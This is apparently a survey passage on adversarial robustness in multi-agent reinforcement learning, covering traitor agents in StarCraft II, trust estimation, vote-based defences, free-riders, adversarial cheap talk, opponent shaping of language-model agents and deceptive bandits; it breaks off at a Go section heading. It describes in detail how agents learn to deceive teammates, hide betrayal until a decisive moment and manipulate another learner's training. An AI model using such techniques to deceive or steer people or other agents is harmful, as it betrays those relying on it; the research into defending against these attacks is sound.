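Many cooperative methods train a central network that estimates the value of the whole team's actions, $Q^{tot}$, by combining a separate estimate $Q^i$ for each agent. After training, each agent acts on its own estimate. In 2021, Phan and colleagues introduced adversarial value decomposition, which adds adversaries to this kind of training.

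ROMANCE, a method from 2023, trains the team against a varied set of attackers. A limited number of times per episode, an attacker can force one member to take the action with the lowest $Q^i$. An evolutionary process produces new attackers. According to *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this process aims for attackers that lower the team's return and differ from one another in the actions they choose. The reasoning is the same as for population training in two-player games.

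Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, noticed a gap in this defence. When an attacker disrupts one soldier at a time, the others learn to rescue it, by healing it or moving in to guard it. Their attack targets the rescuers:

1. The attacker picks a soldier at random and forces it to take the action that lowers $Q^{tot}$ the most.
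2. It works out which other soldiers would change their behaviour the most in response.
3. It overrides those soldiers' actions for the next three steps.

A planning network predicts how the battle will develop, so that the attacker can strike when the whole attack sequence would do the most damage. Each soldier is therefore a traitor for only a few steps at a time.

Lee and colleagues tested seven kinds of team in six StarCraft II scenarios, with five training runs each. The table shows average win rates in per cent. WALL is their own defence, which trains the team against the Wolfpack attack:

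| Team's training | No attack | Random disruption | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random disruption | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| One adversary (Pinto and colleagues' method) | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| Several adversaries (Vinitsky and colleagues' method) | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| Smoothness penalty (ERNIE) | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
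| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The ROMANCE team won 87.5% of battles against the kind of attacker it had trained with and 59.1% against Wolfpack. Its result against Wolfpack was far better than the naive team's, but slightly worse than that of a team trained with random disruption. In a scenario where the team had eight soldiers, ROMANCE won 29% of battles against Wolfpack, the naive team won 11% and WALL won 84%.

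WALL had the usual advantage of facing a familiar kind of attack when it reached 93.4%, although Lee and colleagues trained the test attackers separately. More convincingly, WALL also did better than the ROMANCE team when both faced ROMANCE's own attackers. In replays, soldiers that were not under attack had learned to cover for those that were.

Some less damaging attacks trained teams better than the most damaging one. Teams became more robust when the attacker picked its first target at random than when it picked the soldier whose loss would hurt the most. With eight soldiers, training worked better when the attacker targeted three rescuers rather than four, because attacking four left too few soldiers in action for the team to learn much. Teams that were attacked only at the worst moments were also less robust, because they had seen too little variety.

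### Whether resistance carries over

A much larger study suggests that WALL's resistance to unfamiliar attacks is unusual. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, covering robot hands, groups of quadrotor drones, traffic lights and voltage control in a power grid. They tested three common learning algorithms against thirteen kinds of disturbance, of which six falsified observations, six interfered with actions and one changed the environment. Attacks on observations and actions came in two forms, a weak one on every agent and a stronger one on a single agent. In the stronger action attack, one agent acts as a traitor a fifth of the time by following a bad policy.

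The study separates robustness from resilience, which earlier work often mixed up. Robustness is the reward a team earns while the disturbance continues, and resilience is the reward it earns afterward, starting from whatever bad situation the disturbance left behind. Some teams recovered well from odd positions but failed under constant small errors, while others coped with constant errors but could not recover from a position they had never seen.

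Neither quality carried over reliably from one kind of disturbance to another. A team that withstood weak interference with every agent's actions could fail when one agent's observations were wrong. Teams that cooperated better under normal conditions also coped better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew.

In 9 of the 18 tasks, ordinary training settings influenced the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Better settings alone raised cooperation by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. The same settings also improved methods designed for robustness, raising their robustness by 66% and their cooperation by 89%. Some of the gain in robustness must therefore come from agents playing better in general. Small differences between published defences are also hard to interpret, since better settings could account for them. Having all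 agents share a single network, a standard practice, often hurt results.

### Judging who is loyal

A team that prepares for a traitor in every position may be too cautious with its loyal members. The Bayesian-game defence of Li and colleagues lets each agent learn during the episode whom it can trust. Before an episode begins, one member may secretly become a traitor, and an adversary then chooses that member's actions. The others start with a belief $b$ that a given teammate is the traitor. After seeing the teammate take action $a$, they update it by Bayes' rule:

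$$b_{\text{new}}=\frac{b\,P(a\mid\text{traitor})}{b\,P(a\mid\text{traitor})+(1-b)\,P(a\mid\text{loyal})}.$$

Suppose a soldier starts with a 10% belief that its partner is a traitor. Loyal soldiers join an attack on the weakest enemy 90% of the time, and traitors join 30% of the time. If the partner does not join one attack, the belief rises to $0.07/(0.07+0.09)$, about 44%. After a second failure to join, it reaches 84%.

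Suppose that relying on the partner earns 1 if the partner is loyal and 0 if not, while fighting alone earns 0.4. The soldier should then rely on its partner as long as it puts the chance that the partner is a traitor below 60%. It will keep doing so after one failure, which could have been an accident, and fight alone after two. A soldier that never updated its estimate would rely on a traitor for the whole battle if it started at 10%, and would fight alone even beside a loyal partner if it started at 70%.

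Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how likely loyal members and traitors are to take each action, and a deployed agent doesn't know this. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate the belief directly from what the agent has seen. The network can learn this because the traitor's identity is available during training. The adversary learns faster than the team does, so the team always practises against a traitor close to the worst possible one for its current behaviour.

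For the test, Li and colleagues froze each team and trained a new adversary to control each member in turn. They used a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft II battle of four soldiers against three. A traitor in that battle leaves three loyal soldiers, who can still beat the three enemies. In all three games, the team scored close to the maximum possible under attack. It did as well as an ideal team that knew from the start who the traitor was.

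The replays show how traitors mislead less careful teams. In one battle, a traitor walked away from the fight and two naive soldiers followed it, leaving the last one to face three enemies. In another, the team always allowed for a traitor but did not update its beliefs. The traitor moved forward as if to help, so two wounded soldiers pulled back, and the enemy killed a weaker soldier who was left exposed.

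The belief-based team also resisted falsified observations, which it had never encountered in training. Li and colleagues explain that a falsified observation does harm only by changing an agent's actions, so to the agent's teammates it looks like any other bad action. The mixed results of the 2025 study suggest that this does not hold for every team or task.

A traitor can also try to manipulate the belief. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game in which soldiers do not know each other's roles. A lone enemy soldier has to find and shoot a general whom four other soldiers are trying to rescue. During training, the enemy soldier received a bonus of $-\log\rho$ for each action, where $\rho$ is the factor by which the action would change an observer's belief in its true role. In the example above, a traitor that joins the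 attack cuts the belief from 10% to 3.6%, which earns a bonus of about 1.0. Failing to join brings a penalty of about 1.5. The bonus made the enemy soldier better at deceiving the others and improved its results in the game.

A traitor that joins attacks as often as a loyal soldier can't be detected from that behaviour, but this disguise also requires it to act as a loyal soldier would. It could still behave well until one decisive moment and then betray the team. Li and colleagues' adversaries had an incentive to learn this, since they trained to do as much damage as they could to teams that had finished training, but they did little. However, the games were small and never had more than one traitor.

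### Limiting what one message can do

An agent can also protect itself without working out who is lying. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) limits the influence of each message through a vote. The agent learns a policy that uses its own observation and only $k$ of the messages it receives. When acting, it applies this policy to different sets of $k$ messages and takes the action that gets the most votes.

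The limit on the number of liars follows from counting votes. Suppose an agent receives ten messages and takes one vote from each pair, for 45 votes in total. With two liars, 28 pairs are entirely honest and 17 include a liar, so if the honest pairs agree on an action, it wins. With three liars, only 21 pairs are honest, and the other 24 could outvote them. The protection therefore holds for up to two liars. If the agent considers one message at a time, it holds for up to four, but each vote is then based on very little information.

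If there are enough honest votes at every step and they agree well enough, at least one entirely honest set of messages always supports the winning action. The agent's total reward under attack is then at least the lowest total it could get by acting on random sets of $k$ honest messages. This guarantee can be good when messages mostly repeat each other, but the guaranteed reward could be very low if the agent needs all ten messages to do its job.

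The vote also protects only against what a traitor says. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study traitors that do damage through their actions. A central planner assigns every member an action, but an unknown group of traitors sees the plan and secretly takes different actions. The planner observes the resulting rewards and states but not the traitors' actions, and it has to improve its plans during the attack.

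Sun and Wang measure security regret, which adds up, over all episodes, how far each plan's worst-case reward falls short of the best achievable worst case. They prove that no method can always keep this regret low by watching results. Suppose a team can choose plan X or plan Y, and both have always given a reward of 0.5. In one world, the traitors could reduce X's reward to zero but can't affect Y's. In another, the reverse is true. If the traitors never use this power, the team sees the same rewards in both worlds, so in one of them it will pick the vulnerable plan at least half the time.

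Their learning method therefore comes with a guarantee in two parts. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ joint actions, the expected security regret is at most of order

$$H^2S\sqrt{AK}+\mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The second, $D_K$, measures how much the traitors held back. If they always do their worst, it is zero and the team learns to cope, without ever finding out who they are. If they wait, the team remains exposed to whatever they have not yet done.

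The team may need to randomise its plan if the traitors have to act without seeing it, but a predictable plan can be as good as any if they see it before they act.

### When the adversary only sabotages

Training with an adversary can fail completely in a cooperative game, because the easiest way to lower a teammate's reward is to stop cooperating. Suppose two partners each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One partner also has a third option that gives both of them −1, whatever the other does. An adversary in that partner's place will always take the third option, so the other partner gets −1 for either choice and learns nothing.

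Lauffer and colleagues solve this by requiring the adversary to be rational, in the sense that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner:

$$\pi_{\text{adv}}\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi')\quad\text{for some partner policy }\pi'.$$

The third option is never a best response, so a rational adversary never chooses it. Going left or right is a best response to a partner that goes the same way, so the adversary can choose either, and it will go left against a victim that always goes right. The victim can learn from this and ends up choosing each side half the time, which earns at least 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

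This condition is hard to check for a neural network, so Lauffer and colleagues' method, Rational Policy Gradient, builds it into the training. The adversary practises in a separate copy of the game with a partner that acts as a coach. It tries only to earn as much reward as it can with this coach, so whatever it learns is a sensible way of playing with some partner. The coach adjusts its behaviour so that what the adversary learns will lower the victim's reward when the two play together. To do this, it calculates how a change in its play would alter the adversary's next learning steps. The coach is discarded after training.

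In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, this method exposed a weakness in a cook trained by self-play, which scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with the adversary. The cook had learned that the two always move around each other clockwise, and the adversary went counterclockwise. An ordinary adversary just sabotages the game, for instance by standing in front of the plates.

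In a game where two players have to collect coins of the same colour without seeing each other, a perfect score is about 1. An agent given ordinary adversarial training scored 0 against everyone. An agent trained by self-play scored 0.96 against one kind of rational adversary but only 0.16 against another kind that sought the largest regret. An agent trained against a rational, regret-seeking adversary scored 0.85 against the first kind and 0.84 against the second.

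All of these agents still scored 0 against an adversary that refused to collect coins. Rational Policy Gradient prepares an agent for partners with different habits, but not for a determined traitor. No training could help in this game, because neither player can earn anything alone. In the StarCraft II experiments, adversarial training worked because the loyal soldiers could still win. Lee and colleagues limited how often the attacker could strike, and Li and colleagues gave the team an extra soldier.

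### Free-riders

A disloyal member may want to exploit the team rather than make it fail. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies teams that try to share fairly and members who take advantage of this. In each of 100 rounds, six agents decide whether to claim one unit of a resource or leave it. A single claimant gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, a fraction $c$ is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

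The free-riding factor $\rho$ compares what the free-riders take with their fair share:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{free-riders' share of everything handed out}}{\text{free-riders' share of the team's members}}.$$

A value of 1 is fair. If a lone free-rider in a team of six takes everything, its $\rho$ is 6. This happened to a team that had learned to maximise a standard measure of fair welfare. Its members always left the resource for whoever needed it most, and the free-rider claimed it every time.

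The loyal agents can resist the free-rider by contesting its claims. If the worst-off agent also claims, it gets $(1-c)/2$ instead of nothing, and the free-rider gets the same amount instead of 1. But claiming against loyal teammates needlessly wastes the resource, so Savcı's agents track how often each member claims and how much it has received, and learn to contest only as much as they need to.

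Savcı froze the trained teams and trained a new free-rider against each. Teams that had practised against a scripted free-rider, which always claimed, had a $\rho$ between 1.90 and 2.24, depending on $c$. The range was 1.20 to 1.51 for teams that had practised against a league of learned exploiters, which was a growing pool of all the free-riders trained so far.

The league itself seems to have mattered little, and the benefit probably came from facing an exploiter that learned. In a separate comparison, Savcı trained teams with a single learning exploiter, with four of them, or with the league. At $c=0.3$, all three averaged about 1.48, and at $c=0.5$ they ranged from 1.18 to 1.46 with overlapping margins of error. This comparison covered only the two lower levels of waste, with five runs each, so it doesn't rule out a modest advantage for the league. Results also varied more from run to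 run with a single exploiter.

Adversarial training alone was not enough. Savcı gave three existing fair-sharing methods the same league training, and none became both efficient and hard to exploit above $c=0.3$. The methods' measures of success did not reward the right kind of resistance.

The newly trained free-riders were a weak test. At $c=0.9$, the trained free-rider reached only 1.20 against a league-trained team, whereas a simple script that always claimed reached 3.93, about two thirds of everything handed out. The trained free-rider had learned to avoid punishment. It claimed almost nothing for three quarters of the episode, then claimed 65% of the time in the last quarter, when the team had little time to respond. The script ignored punishment, and at $c=0.9$ an agent gains only 0.05 per round by contesting its claims. The training had therefore taught the team to deter free-riders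 that respond to punishment, but not to stop one that doesn't. Savcı recommends reporting the worse of the two results, which is sensible for any defence that works by deterrence.

A lone free-rider is also harder to spot in a larger team. When Savcı put the agents in teams of 24 without further training, a new free-rider's $\rho$ at $c=0.9$ rose to 8.8. In a team of 48, the loyal agents hardly reacted for about the first 30 rounds. When one member in six was a free-rider, however, larger teams coped at least as well as small ones.

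### What distrust costs a loyal team

Ignoring one's teammates is the simplest form of distrust, but it hurts performance when they are all loyal. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained teams that could not communicate. These scored 6% less than communicating teams when exploring the whole map, 26% less when exploring half of it and 23% less when trying to reach their goals. They still did better on all three tasks than the teams that the selfish agent had lied to, although the teams without communication had no selfish member. In Savcı's game, agents that always claim are safe from free-riders but lose the fraction $c$ of everything, up to 90%.

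Distrust lowers a team's performance much less when it depends on evidence. Savcı's league-trained agents used about 98% of the resource when no free-rider was present. With no traitor present, Li and colleagues' belief-based team did about as well as a standard team that had never trained with one.

In the StarCraft II experiments, WALL's win rate without an attack was as high as the naive team's, and ROMANCE's was less than two points lower. Win rates this close to 100% could hide a small drop in performance, since they don't show how narrowly a team wins. Training with a single adversary, the method of Pinto and colleagues, lowered the average win rate by six points. In the scenario with the largest drop, the win rate averaged 84% with a standard deviation of 34 points, roughly what four good training runs and one disastrous one would produce. Developers who can test a team before deploying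 it could discard the bad run and train again.

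## Manipulators that steer the learning itself, from 2022

An agent can practise against an adversary that attacks its reward at every step. But some adversaries may aim only to shape what the agent has learned by the end of training, and these can be harmless or even helpful until then. An agent that trains alongside such an adversary can end up easier to control than one trained without it.

### Useless messages

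The adversary in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) can only add a few numbers to the victim's observation. The victim still sees the true state $s$, and the numbers affect neither its reward nor what happens next. A rule $f$, fixed while the victim trains, computes them from the current state, so the victim observes the pair $(s, f(s))$. The adversary can't see the victim's actions or its network. Real equivalents might be billboards in the background of driving footage, or tags on the content that a recommender system learns from. The victim doesn't need these numbers, whereas Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent could lie because its teammates relied on its reports.

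A learner that keeps a separate table entry for each observation is immune if all the entries for a state start out equal. In state $s$ it always receives the same message, so it uses only one entry for that state. A different rule would only change which entry it uses, so the learner makes the same updates under every rule and ends up behaving the same way.

A neural network uses the same weights in many states, so learning in one state affects its behaviour in others. Suppose an agent should go left in state A and right in state B. It scores "left" with a weighted sum of three inputs: one that is 1 only in A, one that is 1 only in B, and the message. Learning changes each weight in proportion to its input. If the message is always 0, learning in A has no effect in B. If the message is 3 in both states, a step that raises the score for "left" by 10 units in A also raises it by 9 in B, where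 left is wrong. The agent can still learn to tell the states apart, but more slowly. If the message is 3 in A and −3 in B, the same step lowers the score for "left" in B by 9 units, so the message speeds up learning.

Lu and colleagues also prove that if a learner is guaranteed to find the best policy, the messages can only delay it. Neural networks rarely come with such a guarantee.

The adversary improves only between complete training runs of the victim:

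1. The program makes many slightly different versions of the adversary's rule.
2. It trains new victims from scratch with each version.
3. It shifts the rule towards the versions that did best over the whole of their victims' training.

The tests used cart-pole balancing, a pendulum, a robot arm that reaches for a target and a small version of the game Breakout. Victims did far worse with the adversary than with random messages or zeros. In cart-pole, learning from the early steps of an episode interfered with learning from the late ones, much as in the example above. When Lu and colleagues instead rewarded the sender for the victim's success, the updates supported each other and the victims learned faster.

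To control a victim later, the adversary learns one rule to use during the victim's training and another to use afterwards. For example, the robot arm learns to reach for a blue circle, and the adversary then uses the second rule to try to make it reach for a yellow one. The adversary gets one attempt, on a victim it has never practised on. It did almost as well as an agent that controlled the arm directly.

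The adversary's messages during training made this possible. Lu and colleagues trained other victims with random messages, then let a new adversary practise against each finished victim, but the new adversary still could not fully control the robot arm. In the pendulum task, training with the adversary's messages made victims more controllable and more predictable. All ten victims responded strongly to later messages, and in nearly the same way.

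The same kind of victim did overcome a conventional training adversary. Lu and colleagues gave the method of Pinto and colleagues the same message channel in cart-pole. This adversary had more freedom, since it could change its messages during training, choose them at random and practise directly against the victim, but the victim eventually learned to ignore the channel. Lu and colleagues explain that the conventional adversary attacks the victim's current policy without considering how it will develop. The victim can also easily dismiss changing messages as noise, and it probably has less reason to ignore messages that follow a fixed rule.

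The attack depends on a good simulator of both the task and the learner, and would be much harder without one. In cart-pole, the adversary practised on more than 8 million victims, which took two hours on four graphics processors.

As a first defence, Lu and colleagues suggest removing inputs that outsiders can control and the task does not need. These may be hard to identify. For example, cart-pole agents usually receive four measurements but need only two, and tampering with the other two worked about as well as adding messages.

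### Shaping a naive learner

A manipulator can also steer a learner by playing a game with it. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, define opponent shaping as acting to manipulate how another player learns. After each episode $e$, a naive learner changes its parameters $\phi$ by

$$\phi^{e+1}=\phi^e+\alpha\,\nabla_{\phi}J^e,$$

where $J^e$ is its expected reward in that episode and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The rule treats the other player's behaviour as fixed. But that behaviour affects the learner's reward, so a player who understands the rule can choose moves now for what the learner will do later.

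*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes how opponent-shaping methods developed. In LOLA, from 2018, a player's update takes into account how its behaviour will affect the opponent's next update. LOLA has to know the opponent's learning rule, and it looks only one update ahead. M-FOS, from 2022, avoids both limits by treating a long stretch of the opponent's training as one game. The manipulating player, or shaper, plays a series of episodes called a trial, and the learner updates after each episode. The shaper updates its own parameters only after the trial, to increase its total reward over all the episodes. A move that loses points early can be worthwhile if it teaches the learner a habit that earns the shaper more points later.

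Khan and colleagues add that the shaper needs a memory that lasts from one episode to the next. In rock, paper, scissors, a shaper without one would follow the same policy throughout a trial, and the learner could learn to beat that policy.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tried shaping on language models, using two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. One was a naive learner that saw only the previous round. The other was a shaper that also saw a count of every outcome so far in the trial. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table shows average rewards per round after training:

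| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held its cooperation at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. The learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so training with the shaper left it far more exploitable than an agent that always defects. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come just from having more information.

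Whether shaping harms the learner depends on the game and on what the shaper wants. Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where hunting a stag gives the highest reward but only works if both players do it. Most pairs of naive learners hunted hares instead. Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit in a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, where a shaper and a naive learner scored about 22 points each per episode, compared with 5 to 7 for naive learners. But in their coin-collecting game, the shaper gained 4.6 while the learner lost 3.4.

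The language-model results come from one small model playing games with two moves and no conversation. The researchers tested each shaper with its training partner, so the scores don't show how well it would steer a learner it hadn't trained with.

Other agents can shape a learner even when its parameters no longer change. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents against a varied pool of simple opponents, and the agents learned to adapt to each opponent within an episode. Other agents could then learn to extort them by making cooperation the victims' best reply while taking the larger share. Varied partners made Lim and Soh's robots more robust, but here variety taught the agents to adapt, which made them exploitable. When two extortionists played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

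Some researchers use shaping as a defence for this reason. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary training drove language models to play greedily in the social dilemmas it tested. The paper instead trains them with Advantage Alignment, an existing shaping method that accounts for both how an action affects the other player and how the interaction has gone for the agent. The aim is a strategy that cooperates but is hard to exploit.

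### A leak in the learner's exploration

*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows that an opponent only needs information about the actions a learner tries at random to mislead the learner, without falsifying anything it observes.

In the simplest version, a learner chooses a number $x_1$ and a deceiver chooses $x_2$. Each wants to lower its own cost, $J_1$ or $J_2$, and the learner knows nothing about its cost except the values it observes. In each round, the learner:

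1. picks a direction $\mu_1$, either $+1$ or $-1$, at random;
2. plays $x_1+\delta\mu_1$, where $\delta$ is small;
3. observes its cost and computes $\hat g_1=J_1\mu_1/\delta$;
4. moves $x_1$ a small step in the direction opposite to $\hat g_1$.

If the cost is higher after upward trials than after downward ones, $\hat g_1$ is positive on average and the learner moves down. The average of $\hat g_1$ is close to the slope of $J_1$, as long as the deceiver's moves are unrelated to $\mu_1$.

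Now suppose the deceiver receives a signal $\Theta$ that is correlated with $\mu_1$ before it moves. It plays $x_2+\delta\mu_2+c\,\delta\,\Theta$, where $\mu_2$ is its own random direction and $c$ sets the strength of the deception. For small $\delta$, the learner's cost is approximately

$$J_1(x_1,x_2)+\delta\mu_1\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_1}+\delta(\mu_2+c\,\Theta)\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_2}.$$

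To get the average of $\hat g_1$, multiply this by $\mu_1/\delta$ and average over the random choices. The terms with $\mu_1$ alone and with $\mu_1\mu_2$ average to zero, and $\mu_1^2$ is always 1. Writing $\Gamma$ for the average of $\mu_1\Theta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1]\approx\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_1}+c\,\Gamma\,\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_2}.$$

The last term is a bias. Smaller trials don't remove it, because $\delta$ has cancelled out, and more training doesn't either, because the term has the same form in every round. The deceiver still learns correctly, because it uses only $\mu_2$ to estimate its own slope. The signal can be noisy or intermittent. If the deceiver intercepts it only half the time, $\Gamma$ halves, and the deceiver can compensate, within limits, by doubling $c$.

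For example, take

$$J_1=\tfrac12(x_1-1)^2+\tfrac12x_1x_2,\qquad J_2=\tfrac12(x_2-1)^2+x_1.$$

Without deception, the deceiver settles at $x_2=1$ and the learner at $x_1=0.5$. The deceiver would like $x_1$ to be lower. Suppose it sees $\mu_1$ perfectly and sets $c=0.5$, so that $c\,\Gamma=0.5$. It then raises $x_2$ slightly whenever the learner tries a higher number, which makes higher numbers look worse than they are. With $\delta=0.1$, and leaving out the deceiver's own exploration, the learner observes these costs:

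| Situation | Learner tries 0.1 higher | Learner tries 0.1 lower |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0.5$, no deception | 0.3800 | 0.3800 |
| $x_1=0.5$, deception | 0.3950 | 0.3700 |
| $x_1=0.4$, deception | 0.3875 | 0.3875 |

At 0.5, the deceived learner concludes that it should go lower. It stops where its biased slope is zero:

$$x_1-1+\tfrac12x_2+0.5\cdot\tfrac12x_1=0.$$

With $x_2=1$, this gives $x_1=0.4$. Excluding the small cost of exploring, the learner's cost rises from 0.375 to 0.38, while the deceiver's falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a gain twenty times the learner's loss.

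Tang and colleagues prove that the players converge to a small neighbourhood of such a point if

$$\gamma-|c|\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert\,L>0.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly the original game pulls both players back to equilibrium, and $L$ bounds how quickly $\partial J_1/\partial x_2$ can change. In the example, $\gamma=0.75$ and $L=0.5$, so the left side is $0.75-0.25=0.5$. A larger $c$ can move the learner further, but it requires the deceiver to make larger exploratory moves and weakens the guarantee of convergence. The deception has no effect on the outcome if the learner's cost doesn't depend on the deceiver's action at the original equilibrium.

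In their own simulation, two players divided demand between two shared resources. The deceiver got a noisy signal in 75% of rounds and still reduced its long-run cost by about 1.15, or 14%.

### Hiding the exploration

Breaking the link between $\Theta$ and $\mu_1$ helps this learner, but more practice against the deceiver does not. If $\Gamma=0$, the bias disappears regardless of what the deceiver wants or how large it makes $c$.

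The learner can defend itself by flipping the sign of $\mu_1$ with probability one half after the leak. The deceiver's signal then matches the new direction as often as it opposes it, so the correlation averages to zero. The learner can also draw a new direction after the leak, or delay the leak by a round so that the signal describes a direction the learner has already used. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, each defense brought the players back close to the original equilibrium.

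These remedies fail if the deceiver can see the learner's actual move and respond in the same round, even if the learner chose that move by a secret coin toss. They also protect only against this form of manipulation. A shaper can still teach a learner bad habits through its ordinary moves, and a cheap-talk adversary doesn't need to see the victim's actions.

### Checking the sources of feedback

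Some agents get their reward from other parties. In *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) warned that letting agents reward one another could promote cooperation but would also give a deceiver direct access to a learner's training. One response is for the learner to trust each source of reward according to its track record.

In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) study an agent that learns from a panel of evaluators, most of whom may be biased. In their grid world, the true rewards are 20 for reaching the goal, −50 for stepping in lava, and −0.1 for a square with candy. But 80% of the evaluators rate the candy at 10 and the lava at −1.

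With five evaluators, four of them biased, the average rating for candy is almost 8 and the median is 10. An agent that learns from either number heads for the candy. More sophisticated methods that assess evaluators based on how well they agree with each other also fail when most evaluators are biased.

The proposed method, Epistemic Source Alignment, occasionally checks the ratings against a fact that the agent can verify for itself. If evaluator $m$ gives a rating $y_m$ and the check gives $z$, the evaluator's weight changes to

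$$w_m\leftarrow w_m\,e^{-\eta|y_m-z|},$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast trust changes. The agent then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and learns from the weighted average rating. With $\eta=0.5$, a single check on lava multiplies each biased evaluator's weight by $e^{-24.5}$, less than one ten-billionth. The honest evaluator now has practically all the weight, and the agent learns that candy is worth −0.1.

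The method also worked on a simulated hopping robot when 80% of evaluators penalised forward movement. A standard agent learned to stand still, while the agent using the method hopped roughly as well as one trained on the true reward. The checks made learning only slightly less efficient when no evaluators were biased, but the method failed when all of them were, because it had no honest source to rely on.

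Ghasemi and Crowley's guarantee assumes that honest evaluators agree more closely with the checks than biased ones do, by some margin. Whether this holds depends on what the checks cover. If they cover only lava, an evaluator could be honest about lava, lie about candy and keep its influence. People also have to design the checks by hand.

An evaluator can also tell smaller lies to keep its weight. Suppose the checks are off by $\sigma$ on average. An honest evaluator then disagrees with them by $\sigma$, and one with an average bias of $b$ disagrees by at least $b-\sigma$, so the biased evaluator can match the honest one only if $b\le2\sigma$. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that lies this small are no longer effectively adversarial, but if two actions differ in value by only $\sigma$, a majority with a bias of $2\sigma$ could still make the worse one look better.

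### An alarm for an outmatched agent

An agent without outside facts to check can compare events with its own expectations. Alon and colleagues propose an alarm, the ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP), that does this in the repeated ultimatum game. The receiver expects either a sender that raises its offers after a rejection or one that makes offers at random. Rejecting a random sender's offers achieves nothing, because it doesn't change the later offers.

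A deceiver can exploit this by starting with a generous offer, as a random sender might, and then offering very little. The receiver decides that the sender is random and stops bargaining. Bayes' rule doesn't correct the mistake, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. In simulations, deceptive senders kept 40 to 70% more than the receiver expected.

The alarm applies two tests. The first runs the record of offers through an ordinary file-compression program. A long run of identical low offers compresses much more than a typical random sequence, so it looks suspicious. The second simulates what the receiver would have earned with each familiar type of sender and checks that the receiver's actual total is in the normal range. If no familiar type passes both tests, the receiver rejects every later offer. In a zero-sum game, it would switch to a minimax policy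 instead.

The alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceivers varied their offers and paid more to keep passing for random senders. No setting was best against every sender. Strict settings set off the alarm against truly random senders, and some settings cut the receiver's own reward by more than half when it faced a deceiver.

This defence assumes that the agent has accurate models of ordinary partners, since an error in a model can look like deception. The threat to retaliate works only if enough rounds remain, so it cannot deter a sender that waits until the last round to deceive.

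Checking its earnings could help a learner against the language-model shaper, whose victim earned 0.10 per round when always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test such a check. It would help much less against the deceptive bandit, because a learner could easily mistake a rise in cost from 0.375 to 0.38 for ordinary noise. That learner would do better to hide its exploration.

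## The test in Go, from 2022

The simulated robots that lost to an opponent lying on the floor played worse than people would, so they may have been easy to exploit only because they were weak players. Go is a harder test because the best programs play far better than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group removes the whole group from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

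KataGo, created by David Wu, is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible replies. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. With only 64 visits, a KataGo network from December 2023 has an estimated rating higher than any human has reached.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) argue that Go should be an easy case for defence. An adversary can't falsify what the agent sees and can only make one legal move at a time. The game is zero-sum, so the agent doesn't risk offending honest partners by being suspicious, and a perfect player could be robust without playing any worse. The defenders also knew which weakness to fix, and it was simple enough to explain to a beginner.

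### A ring of stones

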